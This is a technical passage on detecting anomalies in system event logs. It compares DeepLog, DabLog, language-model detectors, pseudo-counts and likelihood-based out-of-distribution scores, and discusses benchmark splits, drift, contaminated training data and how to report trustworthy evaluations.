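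These results are for g = 9. With g = 5, DeepLog missed only one abnormal session, and 99.8% of normal events ranked among the top five. A session has about 19 events, so if the other 0.2% occurred independently across sessions, about 4% of normal sessions, or more than 20,000, would raise an alarm.

A second set of networks predicts the numbers in the log lines, including the time since the previous line. The detector flags a value if the prediction error is unusually large compared with errors on held-out normal data. When Du and colleagues slowed the network connection during the creation of two virtual machines, the detector flagged both cases, although the order of events was normal.

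DeepLog can also learn from its false alarms. On logs from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer, where many event types appear only in certain periods, a network trained on the first 1% of normal entries had a false positive rate of 40.1%. With an additional training step after each false alarm, the rate fell to 1.7%, and the detector still caught every anomaly. These updates rely on someone checking every alarm correctly, because if an operator mistakes a foreign transition for a normal one, the network learns to accept it.

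### Where prediction falls short

*Recompose Event Sequences vs. Predict Next Events* (Yuan, Liu and Zhu, 2021) argues that accepting the top nine of 28 event types is too loose a rule. A detector that ignores the history and always accepts the nine most frequent types classifies 85.58% of HDFS sessions correctly. That accuracy is low, because only about 3% of the sessions are abnormal and a detector that never raised an alarm would be right for about 97%. DeepLog's much lower false positive rate also shows that its network learned more than overall event frequencies.

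They also describe a more troubling false alarm. They had included details such as block sizes in the event types, which raised the number of types to 101. Their next-event predictor then flagged a routine "received block" message because it had predicted a block of 60 to 70 MB and the actual block was a different size. The network's internal representations of the two message variants were close together, yet it ranked the actual variant outside the top 60% of its predictions. Events with similar internal representations therefore do not necessarily get similar probabilities.

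Yuan and colleagues also argue that an event can only be judged together with what comes before and after it. After a program opens file A and reads it twice, nothing in the history indicates that it will open file B next, so a predictor may flag a harmless step. Their alternative, DabLog, is trained on normal data to compress a whole sequence into a short code and reconstruct the sequence from it. It flags sequences that it reconstructs badly. On the HDFS logs with 101 event types, DabLog reached an F1 score of 0.97, against 0.87 for a predictor they built themselves. On network traffic with 706 event types, the scores were 0.80 and 0.57. Their predictor uses a stricter rule than DeepLog's, so these figures do not compare DabLog with the original DeepLog.

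### Language models as log detectors

DeepLog represents event types by arbitrary numbers, so it has no information about a type that was absent from training. A language model uses the wording of the message, so it can identify a new message as a variant of a familiar one. Most current language models are transformers, networks that can relate each word in the input directly to every other word.

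*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of such systems, covers both models trained on labelled sessions and models that predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Next-token models calculate the probability of a log line as the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the detector has to correct for message length, just as it has to correct session scores for session length.

*Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) cites LAnoBERT, which needs no parser and has F1 scores above 0.95 on three public log datasets. The paper also describes three drawbacks of language-model detectors. Most take 1 to 5 seconds per session, while real-time monitoring requires less than 0.1 seconds. Nearly all published models do well on one type of log or in one organisation but fail on new log sources. Their decisions are also hard to explain, as Landauer, Onder and colleagues (2022)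 had already noted in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Log Data*, a survey of 61 neural-network detectors. By contrast, an operator using a table of counts can look up the counts behind an alarm.

Running time matters less for a small system. If the live system behind the example log produced 2,500 sessions a day, each with 20 transitions, checking them all would take between 40 minutes and three and a half hours of computing. Running a simple detector first would reduce the computing needed. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes LogRAG, in which a language model uses retrieved reference material to reassess only the logs that another detector has flagged.

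Suppose the simple detector raises 300 false alarms a day and catches 3.5 foreign transitions. If the language model dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, about 15 false alarms and three real ones would remain, so one alarm in six would be real instead of one in 87. But a second stage cannot recover anything the first stage missed. Its results also depend on the choice of model, the prompt, the training method and how the logs are presented. *From Noise to Signal* warns that naming specific anomaly keywords in the prompt may influence how the model classifies borderline cases.

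### Pseudo-counts

A probability does not show how much data it is based on. Under add-one smoothing, an event that never followed B and an event that followed A 93 times both have a probability of about 0.019. A neural network's output has the same limitation, and the network has no row totals to check for the amount of data.

Bellemare and colleagues recover this information by measuring how much the probability of an item changes when the model trains on it once more. Let ρ be the probability before this extra step and ρ′ the probability after it. If the model behaved like a table in which the item had a count of N̂ out of a total of n̂, then

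ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

For an item seen once in 100 observations, an ordinary count table gives ρ = 1/100 and ρ′ = 2/101. The numerator is 0.01 × 99/101 and the denominator is 99/10,100, so N̂ = 1, the true count.

The formula also separates the two events with a probability of 0.019. For the event that never followed B, ρ is 1/54 and ρ′ is 2/55, which gives a pseudo-count of 1. The event that followed A 93 times has a pseudo-count of 94. Each pseudo-count is the real count plus the 1 that add-one smoothing adds. The total n̂ is 54 for B and 5,050 for A, so a detector could use n̂ to report "too little data" for B.

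With a neural network, the result depends on the size of the training step. Suppose one step moves the probability of the item a fraction a of the way towards 1, so that ρ′ = ρ + a(1 − ρ). The formula then becomes

N̂ = ρ(1 − a)/a.

In a table of n observations, the step size a is 1/(n + 1) and the pseudo-count N̂ equals the real count. If a is fixed at 0.001, A's successor with probability 0.0002 has a pseudo-count of 0.2 instead of 1, and doubling a halves that. Bellemare and colleagues prove that pseudo-counts stay proportional to real counts only if the model's step size shrinks at the right rate, roughly as 1/n.

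The method was tested on the game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The program alternately waited and moved forward for 250,000 frames at a time. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at first and grew with the number of crossings. By the end, the chicken had reached the far side 1,285 times and had been at its starting position about 140,000 times. The two pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, and their ratio differed from the ratio of the real counts.

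During one waiting period, the pseudo-count for crossing rose slightly even though the chicken never crossed, because the screens in the two situations look similar. This effect is useful for exploration, the method's purpose, where a program receives a bonus for reaching states with low pseudo-counts. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus led the program to explore 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. In novelty detection, a foreign transition can look familiar because its pseudo-count rises with those of the normal transitions it resembles.

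*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) uses an approximation based on the prediction gain, ln ρ′ − ln ρ:

N̂ ≈ 1/(e^gain − 1).

For the item seen once in 100 observations, this gives 1.02. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) points out that pseudo-counts are still hard to compute. They need a powerful model that learns from the data strictly in order, and training on an item must always raise its probability. A detector would also have to undo the extra training step after each check, or it would gradually learn to accept foreign transitions.

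### COTD, a detector for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a state is often a list of continuous measurements, such as positions and speeds. Prashant and colleagues model the transitions between such states with a detector called COTD. It is meant to detect when the program reaches a state it seldom encountered in training or when the environment responds differently from the training environment.

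They formally define a step as out-of-distribution if the probability that the observed next state differs from the one expected from training is above a tolerance δ. For discrete states, they suggest using the most frequent successor as the expected state. The definition deliberately covers steps from highly random states as well as foreign steps. State C has 40 equally likely successors, so 39 of every 40 normal steps from it would differ from the expected one. Applying this definition to an event log would therefore bring back the false alarms that tail probabilities avoid.

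The detector uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. One compresses the next state into a short random code, given the current state, and the other reconstructs the next state from that code and the current state. After training on normal transitions, the reconstruction error should be small for familiar steps and large for unfamiliar ones. COTD trains five of these models from different random starting points, collects their errors on further normal transitions, and sets the cut-off so that a share δ of these errors fall below it. It flags a new transition if none of the five models has an error below the cut-off.

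Prashant and colleagues claim that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ. But the calibration uses only normal transitions, so it cannot guarantee anything about foreign ones without a further assumption, such as that foreign errors tend to be at least as large as normal ones. Even with that assumption, the guaranteed detection rate for δ = 0.05 is 75% rather than the claimed 95%, because each of the five models can have a 5% chance of an error below the cut-off, and one such error is enough to prevent an alarm.

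The same calculation shows that the detector would flag at least 75% of normal transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate leads to many false alarms, and they use several models to reduce them. Adding models reduces false alarms but can also reduce detections.

They tested COTD in four simulated environments: a lunar lander, a four-legged robot (Ant), a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. In half of the 2,000 episodes for each environment, they changed a physical property such as gravity or disturbed the program's actions. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a random foreign case gets a more unusual score than a random normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

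| Environment | Changed environment: COTD | Changed environment: best other detector | Unfamiliar states: COTD | Unfamiliar states: best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.762 | 0.657 | 0.852 | 0.850 |
| Ant | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.936 | 0.877 |
| Pendulum | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.797 | 0.823 |
| CartPole | 0.747 | 0.706 | 0.771 | 0.755 |

COTD has the highest AUC in seven of the eight comparisons, though several margins are small. For disturbed actions alone, the DEXTER detector does better in three of the four environments. AUC summarises performance over all cut-offs, so these results do not test the claimed guarantee, which concerns one particular cut-off.

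### Foreign data with a higher likelihood

Many learned detectors use the likelihood as the score. This is the probability the model assigns to an item if the data are discrete, or the density (probability per unit of volume) if they are continuous. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this score can fail badly. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The average surprise, or negative log-likelihood, was 3.464 bits per colour value for new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.389 for house numbers. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the model gave the house numbers a higher log-likelihood by an average of about 3,300 bits per image.

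A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. The failure also occurred with PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, much as DeepLog predicts a log one event at a time. It did not occur when a model trained on house numbers was tested on CIFAR-10.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the foreign data are simpler than the training data. The reason is easiest to see from an identity for the average surprise of data from a process Q under a model p:

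average surprise = H(Q) + KL(Q‖p).

H(Q) is the entropy of the process and KL(Q‖p) is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model. A foreign process has a positive divergence, but its average surprise will still be below that of normal data if its entropy is low enough.

The same can happen in an event log. Suppose again that every step of a system resembles a step from state D, with options of 98% and 2%, and that the model is exactly right. The average surprise of normal sessions is then their entropy, 0.14 bits per step. A process stuck in a loop that always takes the common option has an entropy of zero and a divergence of 0.03 bits per step. Its average surprise is therefore about a fifth of the normal value, so a detector that flags high surprise would miss it. But the loop is very unlikely under normal behaviour, since a normal session of 1,000 steps contains about 20 rare steps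 on average and has about a two in a billion chance of containing none.

### Typicality tests

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) explains the failure in a similar way. The most probable individual outcomes can be very unlike the outcomes that normally occur. The paper proposes a test that flags a group of items if its average log-likelihood is too far above or below that of normal data. In the paper's experiments, the test detected the foreign images in several cases where likelihood alone had failed.

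For sessions of 1,000 steps in the example above, the average surprise has a standard deviation of about 0.025 bits. The stuck process's average surprise is 4.5 standard deviations below the mean, so a two-sided test detects it easily. The test cannot detect it in sessions of ten steps, because 82% of normal sessions of that length also contain no rare step.

The test also misses any foreign process whose average surprise is normal. A session with 980 common steps followed by 20 rare ones has a typical average, although normal sessions almost never contain such a run of rare steps.

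### Density depends on the representation

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect model would not solve the problem for continuous data. Their starting point is that rewriting the data in another form without losing information should not change which items are anomalous. Density-based detectors violate this principle. If a reversible function f converts a measurement x into f(x), the density becomes

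new density = old density/|f′(x)|.

Suppose the waiting time between two log entries has a density of 2 per second at 0.1 seconds and 0.05 per second at 10 seconds. The short wait then has 40 times the density of the long one. If the operator records the natural logarithm of the waiting time instead, each density is multiplied by the waiting time. The densities become 0.2 and 0.5, so the long wait now has the higher density. Both scales contain the same information, and taking logarithms of waiting times is common.

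Le Lan and Dinh prove that converting the data to suitable new coordinates can produce almost any desired ranking of points by density. One conversion makes the density equal everywhere, so neither a likelihood score nor a typicality test can distinguish any points. Another swaps the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

A likelihood ratio avoids this problem, because any conversion multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The ratio uses a background model in place of the unknown foreign process, and for logs an operator could train this model on data from many other systems. Le Lan and Dinh consider ratios more promising than density alone, but point out that choosing a background model means guessing how anomalies are distributed.

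Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, defend density on similar grounds. They prove that density is the best possible score if foreign data are spread uniformly over the chosen representation, the same kind of condition that makes raw probability the best score for transitions. They suggest that a suitable representation may always exist, but finding it would require knowledge of the foreign data.

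They used features from a trained image classifier instead of raw pixels and report results comparable to leading methods. A density model for CIFAR-10 had an AUC of 0.87 against CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other objects, and a model for CIFAR-100 had an AUC of 0.73 against CIFAR-10. A good representation evidently helps, but scoring by likelihood still produces many errors when the two datasets are similar.

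### The dispute in 2026

In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested whether the failure extends beyond images. On 47 tabular datasets, a simple likelihood score had the highest average AUC of 14 detectors, 0.858 against 0.836 for the next best. They attribute the difference from images to the smaller number of variables, usually below 100, and to weaker correlations between them. They tuned every detector's settings on these same datasets, so all the AUCs are somewhat inflated.

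Their finding that the failure is rare also depends on how they define it. They count a failure only if most other detectors outperform likelihood and each of those does so by a clear margin. On a yeast dataset, likelihood had an AUC below 0.5, so it tended to rate anomalies as more normal than the normal data. Seven of the 13 other detectors did better, but one did so by only 0.0002, so the case did not count. The definition is meant to exclude datasets that are hard for every method, but an operator using likelihood there would still do worse than guessing. The comparison of average AUC does not depend on this definition and is stronger evidence that likelihood can work well on data with few variables.

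For images, researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists three explanations: the difference between probable and typical outcomes, errors in the trained models, and low-level features, such as textures, that many kinds of image share. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) supports the entropy explanation, since raising the entropy of the foreign data improved detection on ten pairs of datasets.

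Other recent methods do not rely on the likelihood alone. *The Signal in the Noise* converts data into what should be random noise and tests whether the result has the expected distribution. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that earlier fixes, including ratios and typicality tests, reduce a model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method compares likelihoods at many points inside the model, but it works only on batches of items.

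### Which objections apply to transitions

Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of categories affects the probabilities of discrete events much as the choice of representation affects densities. Renaming the event types leaves every probability unchanged, because there is no volume to stretch or compress, but splitting a type into several does not. Suppose that "received block" follows a state 2% of the time. If the parser splits it into 40 equally likely block sizes, each variant has a probability of 0.05%, and a cut-off of 0.1% flags all of them. A tail probability avoids this particular false alarm because it adds the variants together again. In a language model, the division of text into tokens is another such choice.

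The problem with simple foreign data carries over, but mainly to scores for whole sessions. A single transition is one choice among perhaps 50 events, while a session of 1,000 steps has almost as many parts as a small image has pixels. Checking single transitions would not detect the stuck process either, but comparing frequencies, as LogCDM does, would reveal the missing rare steps.

Model errors are a greater concern for neural networks than for tables. A table shows that B has only four visits, but a network may give B's usual successor a probability near 1 without showing how little data supports it, and its predictions for histories unlike any in the training log can be too high or too low. Pseudo-counts address this problem, but only if the training steps are suitable.

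A learned model also leaves the missing mass of the example log at 0.6%, because it does not change which transitions the log contains. It can only help decide which unseen transitions should raise an alarm. Suppose it accepts 90% of the unseen normal transitions but also half of the unseen foreign ones. False alarms would fall from 300 to 30 a day and catches from 3.5 to 1.75, so about one alarm in 18 would be real. An operator can measure how many normal transitions the model accepts on held-out data from the healthy system, but measuring the loss in catches requires examples of foreign behaviour.

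## Testing a detector on logs it has not seen

Few operators have the examples of foreign behaviour needed to measure sensitivity, so most published tests use a handful of public logs with labelled faults or attacks. Scores on these logs are often close to perfect, partly because of how researchers divide the log and choose the cut-off.

### Four detectors on the same programs

Warrender and colleagues compared four detectors in 1999 on system calls from eight Unix programs, including a mail server, a print service and a login program. The table gives the average detection rates at the settings they selected after seeing the results:

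| Detector | What it flags | Intrusions detected |
|---|---|---|
| List | Sequences of six calls absent from the training data | 96.9% |
| List with rarity threshold | The same, plus sequences that make up less than 0.001% of the training data | 96.9% |
| Rule induction | Sequences that break a reliable rule for predicting the last call from the earlier ones | 95.3% |
| Hidden Markov model | Calls that require an improbable change of hidden state or an improbable output | 96.9% |

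Warrender and colleagues measured false alarms on about 77 million calls from normal use. The hidden Markov model was the most accurate on average, but training it on the largest data set took about two months, while each of the others took a few hours. No detector was best for every program, and results differed more between programs than between detectors. They concluded that the choice of data to monitor matters more than the choice of method.

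The rarity threshold only added false alarms. One reason is that a fixed percentage corresponds to very different counts in training sets of different sizes:

| Program | System calls in the training data | Highest count below 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| sendmail (mail) | 2,309,419 | 22 |
| named (network names) | 677,340 | 6 |
| lpr (printing, at MIT) | 568,733 | 5 |
| stide (sequence analysis) | 246,750 | 2 |
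| login | 8,894 | none |

For sendmail, the detector flagged sequences that had occurred up to 22 times in normal operation. For login, the threshold had no effect, because a single occurrence was more than 0.001% of the data. It would have no effect on the example log for the same reason.

Warrender and colleagues point to a second problem, which is that a few sequences can make up most of a log, for example when a screen-locking program repeats the same five calls for two days. All other normal sequences then have very low frequencies. Dividing each count by its row total, as a transition table does, reduces this effect when the repetition involves only a few states.

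The detection rates also need careful interpretation, because the attack on the print service consisted of 1,001 print jobs and an alarm on any one of them counted as a detection. A detector that flagged 0.5% of jobs at random would detect the attack 99.3% of the time. False alarms, by contrast, were counted per decision. A typical recording contained about a thousand calls, so a false positive rate of 0.001 would mean roughly one false alarm per recording.

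### How simple detectors perform on public logs

Many later detectors use neural networks to learn the order of events. *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2024) examined six public data sets and found that most of the anomalies have little to do with order. Simple detectors achieved high detection rates on these data sets.

The accompanying code repository, *anomaly detection log datasets*, gives results for the file-system log HDFS after training on about 1% of the normal sessions:

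| What the detector looks for | Abnormal sessions detected | Normal sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New event types | 36.0% | 0.02% |
| Unusual session length | 37.0% | 0.01% |
| Either of these | 53.7% | 0.03% |
| New pairs of consecutive events | 80.4% | 0.24% |
| New sequences of three events | 93.3% | 0.59% |
| Event counts unlike any in training | 99.0% | 0.25% |

The last detector counts how often each event type occurs in a session, ignoring order, and flags the session if these counts are too far from those of every training session. It misses about 1% of abnormal sessions, compared with 20% for the detector of new pairs, and has almost the same false positive rate.

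On this data set, the order of events could add very little to the event counts. Only 316 of the 16,838 abnormal sessions have the same event counts as some normal session, and 17 of those also have the same order. Therefore, at most 299 abnormal sessions, or 1.8%, can be distinguished from normal ones only by order.

A similar detector in another repository, *count vector clustering*, flagged 376 of 553,366 normal HDFS sessions and missed 12 of the 16,838 abnormal ones, an error rate of about 0.07% in each case. DeepLog flagged 0.15% of normal sessions and missed 4.1% of abnormal ones.

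In logs from the supercomputer Blue Gene/L (BGL), a detector can find almost all the anomalies just by flagging event types that were absent from its training data. After training on a random 1% of the normal lines, such a detector flagged 99.95% of the anomalous lines and 0.11% of the normal ones. A high score on BGL is therefore poor evidence that a detector can recognise common events in the wrong order.

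A better sequence model may also not remove the causes of the remaining errors. *LogNEO* (2026) reports an inspection of 50 false alarms from its language-model detector on HDFS. Rare but valid operations, such as emergency block recovery, caused 62% of them, and parser errors caused 28%. A longer training log would help with the rare operations. Of 50 missed anomalies, about 70% involved abnormal values, such as block counts, which the sequence of event types does not contain.

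These benchmarks mostly record failures, and an adversary may keep to transitions that have already been seen.

### Random and chronological splits

Xiao, Sung and colleagues tested how much scores depend on how the data is split into training and test sets (*Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, 2026). The HDFS log dataset contains 575,061 sessions but only 589 different patterns of event counts. When they assigned 30% of the sessions to the test set at random, 99.95% of those sessions had the same counts as some training session, so a model could score well by memorising which patterns were abnormal.

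They therefore tried a second split that kept all sessions with the same counts together, so every test pattern was new. The released HDFS sessions have no reliable time order, but the BGL log does. They trained on the first 70% of it and tested on the rest, using windows of 100 lines.

Their main measure is average precision. They rank the test items from most to least suspicious, calculate the share of anomalies among the items up to and including each anomaly, and average these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.10 on BGL, where a tenth of the windows are anomalous.

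| Model | HDFS, random | HDFS, new patterns | BGL, random | BGL, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on event counts | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| XGBoost (many decision trees) on event counts | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| XGBoost on the wording of messages | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |
| Recurrent network on event order | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |

The models score similarly on random splits, but on the other splits every score drops and the ranking changes. Logistic regression, the simplest model, does best on new HDFS patterns, while the model that uses the wording of log messages does best on later BGL data. The HDFS results also vary a great deal depending on which patterns are in the test set.

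All these models learned from labelled anomalies, so their scores cannot be carried over directly to novelty detectors. Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, tested DeepLog, which learns only from normal data, on one-hour windows of BGL:

| Split | Anomalous windows detected | Normal windows flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.3% | 1.0% | 0.927 |
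| By time | 98.8% | 56.3% | 0.426 |

DeepLog flags every event type that did not occur in training. A random split gives the training data event types from the whole period, so few are new in the test data. When the data are split by time, new event types in normal operation cause most of the false alarms. Long windows also raise the figure, because an hour contains about 1,300 events on average and one flagged event is enough to flag the whole hour. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.06% per event would flag 56% of normal hours.

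In *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*, Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026) report a different result for four simple unsupervised detectors tested on seven data sets. The average AUC was 0.625 with training data in chronological order and 0.617 with shuffled data. But shuffling helped a decision tree trained on labels, raising its AUC from 0.867 to 0.950.

They suggest that shuffling made little difference because they usually trained on only 5% of the data. Their use of AUC may also explain the result, since AUC does not depend on a cut-off. If new behaviour raises all scores by the same amount, the AUC stays the same but the number of false alarms can increase sharply, so a stable AUC does not show that a cut-off set on old data still works.

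The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends splitting the data by time for any claim about future performance. This is still not standard practice. For example, *NLLog* (2026), which describes a log detector, lists chronological tests on HDFS and BGL as future work.

### Drift

The estimates in the earlier sections assume that new normal transitions come from the same process as the training log. Drift breaks this assumption. Good–Turing can estimate how often the old process would produce an unseen transition, but it cannot predict what a software update will add. Likewise, a conformal p-value compares a new score with old scores, which may no longer describe normal behaviour.

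In the chronological test on BGL, 1,222 of the 2,746 event types first appeared in the last 30% of the log. New event types alone do not prove drift, because the first 70% might simply have missed many rare ones. But the counts allow a check. If the lines were exchangeable, the chance that a line in the test period has a new type would be at most the missing mass at the split, which is about N₁/n. The test period is 3/7 as long as the training period, so the expected number of new types is at most about

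(3/7) × N₁.

Only 1,524 types occurred in the training period, so N₁ cannot be higher than that, and the expected number of new types cannot be much above 653. The actual number was almost twice that. Bursts of repetition probably don't explain the excess, because the same limit applies if each burst counts as a single draw.

New event types were also common among the anomalies. In the test by Xiao and colleagues, 55.5% of the anomalous windows contained at least one. *FAME* (2026) reports that 79.8% of the anomalous lines in its BGL test data had event types absent when the detector was set up. A detector that flags everything new will therefore find most anomalies on this log, but it will also flag normal behaviour that has changed.

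Performance can vary greatly from one period to the next. Xiao and colleagues trained the count-based XGBoost model on the first 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of BGL and tested each version on the next 10% of the log. The average precision was 0.902, 0.376, 0.588 and 0.332, respectively. Each training set contained the previous one, so adding data did not reliably improve the result. Testing on only the first of these periods would have made the model look much better.

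### How to notice drift

The simplest check compares the number of alarms with the number predicted from the training log, which is 200 to 400 a day for the example log. After a week of stable operation, the observed daily average is a better baseline. If alarms are independent and average 300 a day, their standard deviation is about 17, so a jump to 400 is clear evidence of a change. In practice, alarms cluster, so it is better to count each new transition once than to count every alarm it raises.

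A software update and a foreign process can both produce 100 extra alarms, so you cannot tell the cause of a change from the number of alarms. A small number of foreign transitions will also be hidden by the normal variation. In the example, the detector catches 3.5 a day, far too few to notice in a total of about 300. A list of seen transitions also misses changes in how common those transitions are. Detecting those changes requires comparing frequencies, for example with LogCDM's chi-square score.

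The training log can be tested for drift before the detector goes live. Set aside the last tenth of the log and count the distinct transitions that occur there but not in the first nine tenths. If order does not matter, a transition with a count of c has a chance of about 0.1^c of occurring only in the last tenth. For the example log, the expected number is

60 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.001 ≈ 6.3.

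Fewer than 1% of random reorderings would give a count of 15 or more. If the last tenth contains that many, the process was probably changing during the recording, and the Good–Turing estimate is likely to be too low for the period that follows.

Repeating such a test every day at a 1% error rate will give about four false warnings a year. A betting test avoids this buildup of false warnings. The operator calculates a conformal p-value for each new session by comparing it with all earlier ones and breaking ties at random. If the sessions are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

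The operator starts with an imaginary capital of 1. After each session, the capital doubles if the p-value is at most 0.1 and shrinks to 8/9 of its value otherwise. If there is no drift, the capital stays the same on average, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the test runs.

If drift raises the share of p-values below 0.1 from 10% to 20%, the capital will typically reach 100 after about 100 sessions, or an hour's traffic at 2,500 sessions a day. But if the share rises only to 12%, the capital tends to shrink and the test will probably miss the change. Other bets detect small shifts better but are slower to react to large ones. The test will also react to regular cycles, such as a different workload at night, unless the operator compares sessions from similar times.

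### The cost of updating the counts

If normal behaviour has changed, the operator can add the new data to the counts, but the detector adapts slowly when the training log is long. Suppose the log covers 100 days and contains 2.5 million visits to state A, and that after an update a new event follows A 10% of the time. One day later, the event has followed 2,500 of 2,525,000 visits. Its empirical frequency is still just below 0.001, so a detector with a cut-off of 0.001 would have flagged it all day.

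Discarding old data makes the table adapt faster but removes rare normal behaviour. If the operator keeps only the last week, a job that runs once a month will look new every time. The missing mass also increases, because the table contains fewer transitions. The best period to keep depends on how quickly the system changes and how often its rare jobs run.

The more serious risk is that the detector learns foreign behaviour as normal, as a growing list does after a single alarm. Warrender and colleagues raise this concern about Emerald, another SRI detector, which could continually update its profile, giving more weight to recent data. An intruder could gradually change what such a detector treats as normal.

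Checking every new transition before adding it reduces this risk, but 300 alarms a day are too many for one person to check. It takes less work to add a transition only after it has occurred in several sessions on different days. This delays the updates, and a foreign process that continues for long enough will still have its transitions added. It also helps to keep an unchanged copy of the original table and compare the current one with it, because many small updates can add up to a large difference that is not visible in any single update.

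Every update also changes the detector's scores, so the operator needs new calibration data to set the cut-off again.

### Anomalies in the training log

The training log can also contain foreign behaviour from the start. One detector that Nyyssölä and colleagues tested counts the terms in a log line or session that never occurred in training. A term can be a word, a group of three characters or an event type. When anomalies remained in the training data, this detector often had an AUC of exactly 0.5, no better than chance. It only checks whether a term occurred in training, so a single anomaly in the training data makes the terms it contains look normal.

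Removing the anomalies from the training data raised the average AUC of the four detectors from 0.538 to 0.702. The effect depended on the data set. On HDFS, where 2.9% of sessions are abnormal, nearly all the detectors worked well even without this step. Results were worst on logs from the supercomputer Spirit, where two thirds of the lines are anomalous. Detectors that treat rare events as suspicious often did worse than chance there, because anomalies were more common than normal behaviour.

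An operator is unlikely to face so many anomalies, but a few can still matter. If one transition in 10,000 is foreign, the example log has a 63% chance of containing at least one. If one of the log's 60 singletons is foreign, a detector that flags only unseen transitions will accept it whenever it recurs. Flagging singletons as well would catch it, but would also raise 250 more false alarms a day. If the foreign process made the same transition five times during the recording, even a rule that flags counts of up to two would miss it.

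Models that use probabilities can be less sensitive to contamination than a list. Le and Zhang added anomalies to the training data of detectors that usually learn only from normal logs. LogAnomaly predicts the next event much as DeepLog does, and 1% contamination on HDFS lowered its F1 score only from 0.915 to 0.897, probably because a few anomalous examples do not raise an event's predicted probability enough to place it among the expected events. Two models trained on labelled data lost more than a third of their F1 scores when 1% of the labels were wrong.

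Removing anomalies one by one requires labels, which operators seldom have. Nyyssölä and colleagues recommend training on periods when engineers have confirmed that the system was stable. This should exclude known failures, but a foreign process that nobody noticed would remain in the log.

### Cut-offs chosen with labels

Labels can also make a detector look better than it would be in use. Nyyssölä and colleagues tried up to 20 cut-offs for each detector and used the labels to find the best one when calculating F1 scores. They state that this is impossible without labels and that the scores only show what could be achieved. An operator with a log of normal behaviour can choose a cut-off for a given false positive rate, but cannot know which cut-off will best separate normal behaviour from anomalies that have not happened yet.

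Their results include two striking examples:

| Data set | Average AUC | Average F1 with the best cut-off | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit | 0.466 | 0.809 | about 0.80 |
| Hadoop | 0.645 | 0.884 | about 0.89 |

The last column follows from the share of anomalies in the complete data sets, 67% for Spirit and 80% for Hadoop. On Spirit, the detectors ranked items slightly worse than chance, but the F1 score still looks respectable because most lines are anomalous. Le and Zhang found the same problem with DeepLog, which scored 0.929 on Spirit even though it flagged 61% of normal windows. They recommend also reporting specificity, the share of normal windows that the detector accepts.

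Even a cut-off chosen on separate labelled data may not work on later logs. Xiao and colleagues chose theirs on a validation set taken from the training data. For XGBoost with message wording on BGL, the F1 score was 0.955 with a random split and 0.492 with a split by time. With the split by time, the ranking was worse and the cut-off came from an earlier period with different scores.

*RankShift* (2026), which describes a detector of changes in event frequencies, uses one test to measure how well the detector ranks anomalies and another to measure how many false alarms it raises. The false-alarm test uses three separate sets of normal windows: one as a reference, one to set the cut-off and one to test it. On BGL, all three sets come from the second half of the log, so the test gives a fair estimate of false alarms for a detector that has just been recalibrated, but not for one that has run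 for months with an old cut-off.

### What a trustworthy test reports

- The dates of the training, calibration and test data, and whether the parser and the list of event types stayed fixed after training.
- The share of test sessions that repeat a pattern from training, and the score of a simple detector that looks only for new event types or unusual lengths.
- How the researchers kept anomalies out of the training log, and how the results change if some remain.
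- How they chose the cut-off, and whether they used labelled anomalies to do so.
- The number of false alarms per day at that cut-off, compared with the number predicted from the training log.
- The sensitivity for each kind of foreign behaviour, and what counts as one detection.
- Results for several later periods, both with and without updates to the detector.
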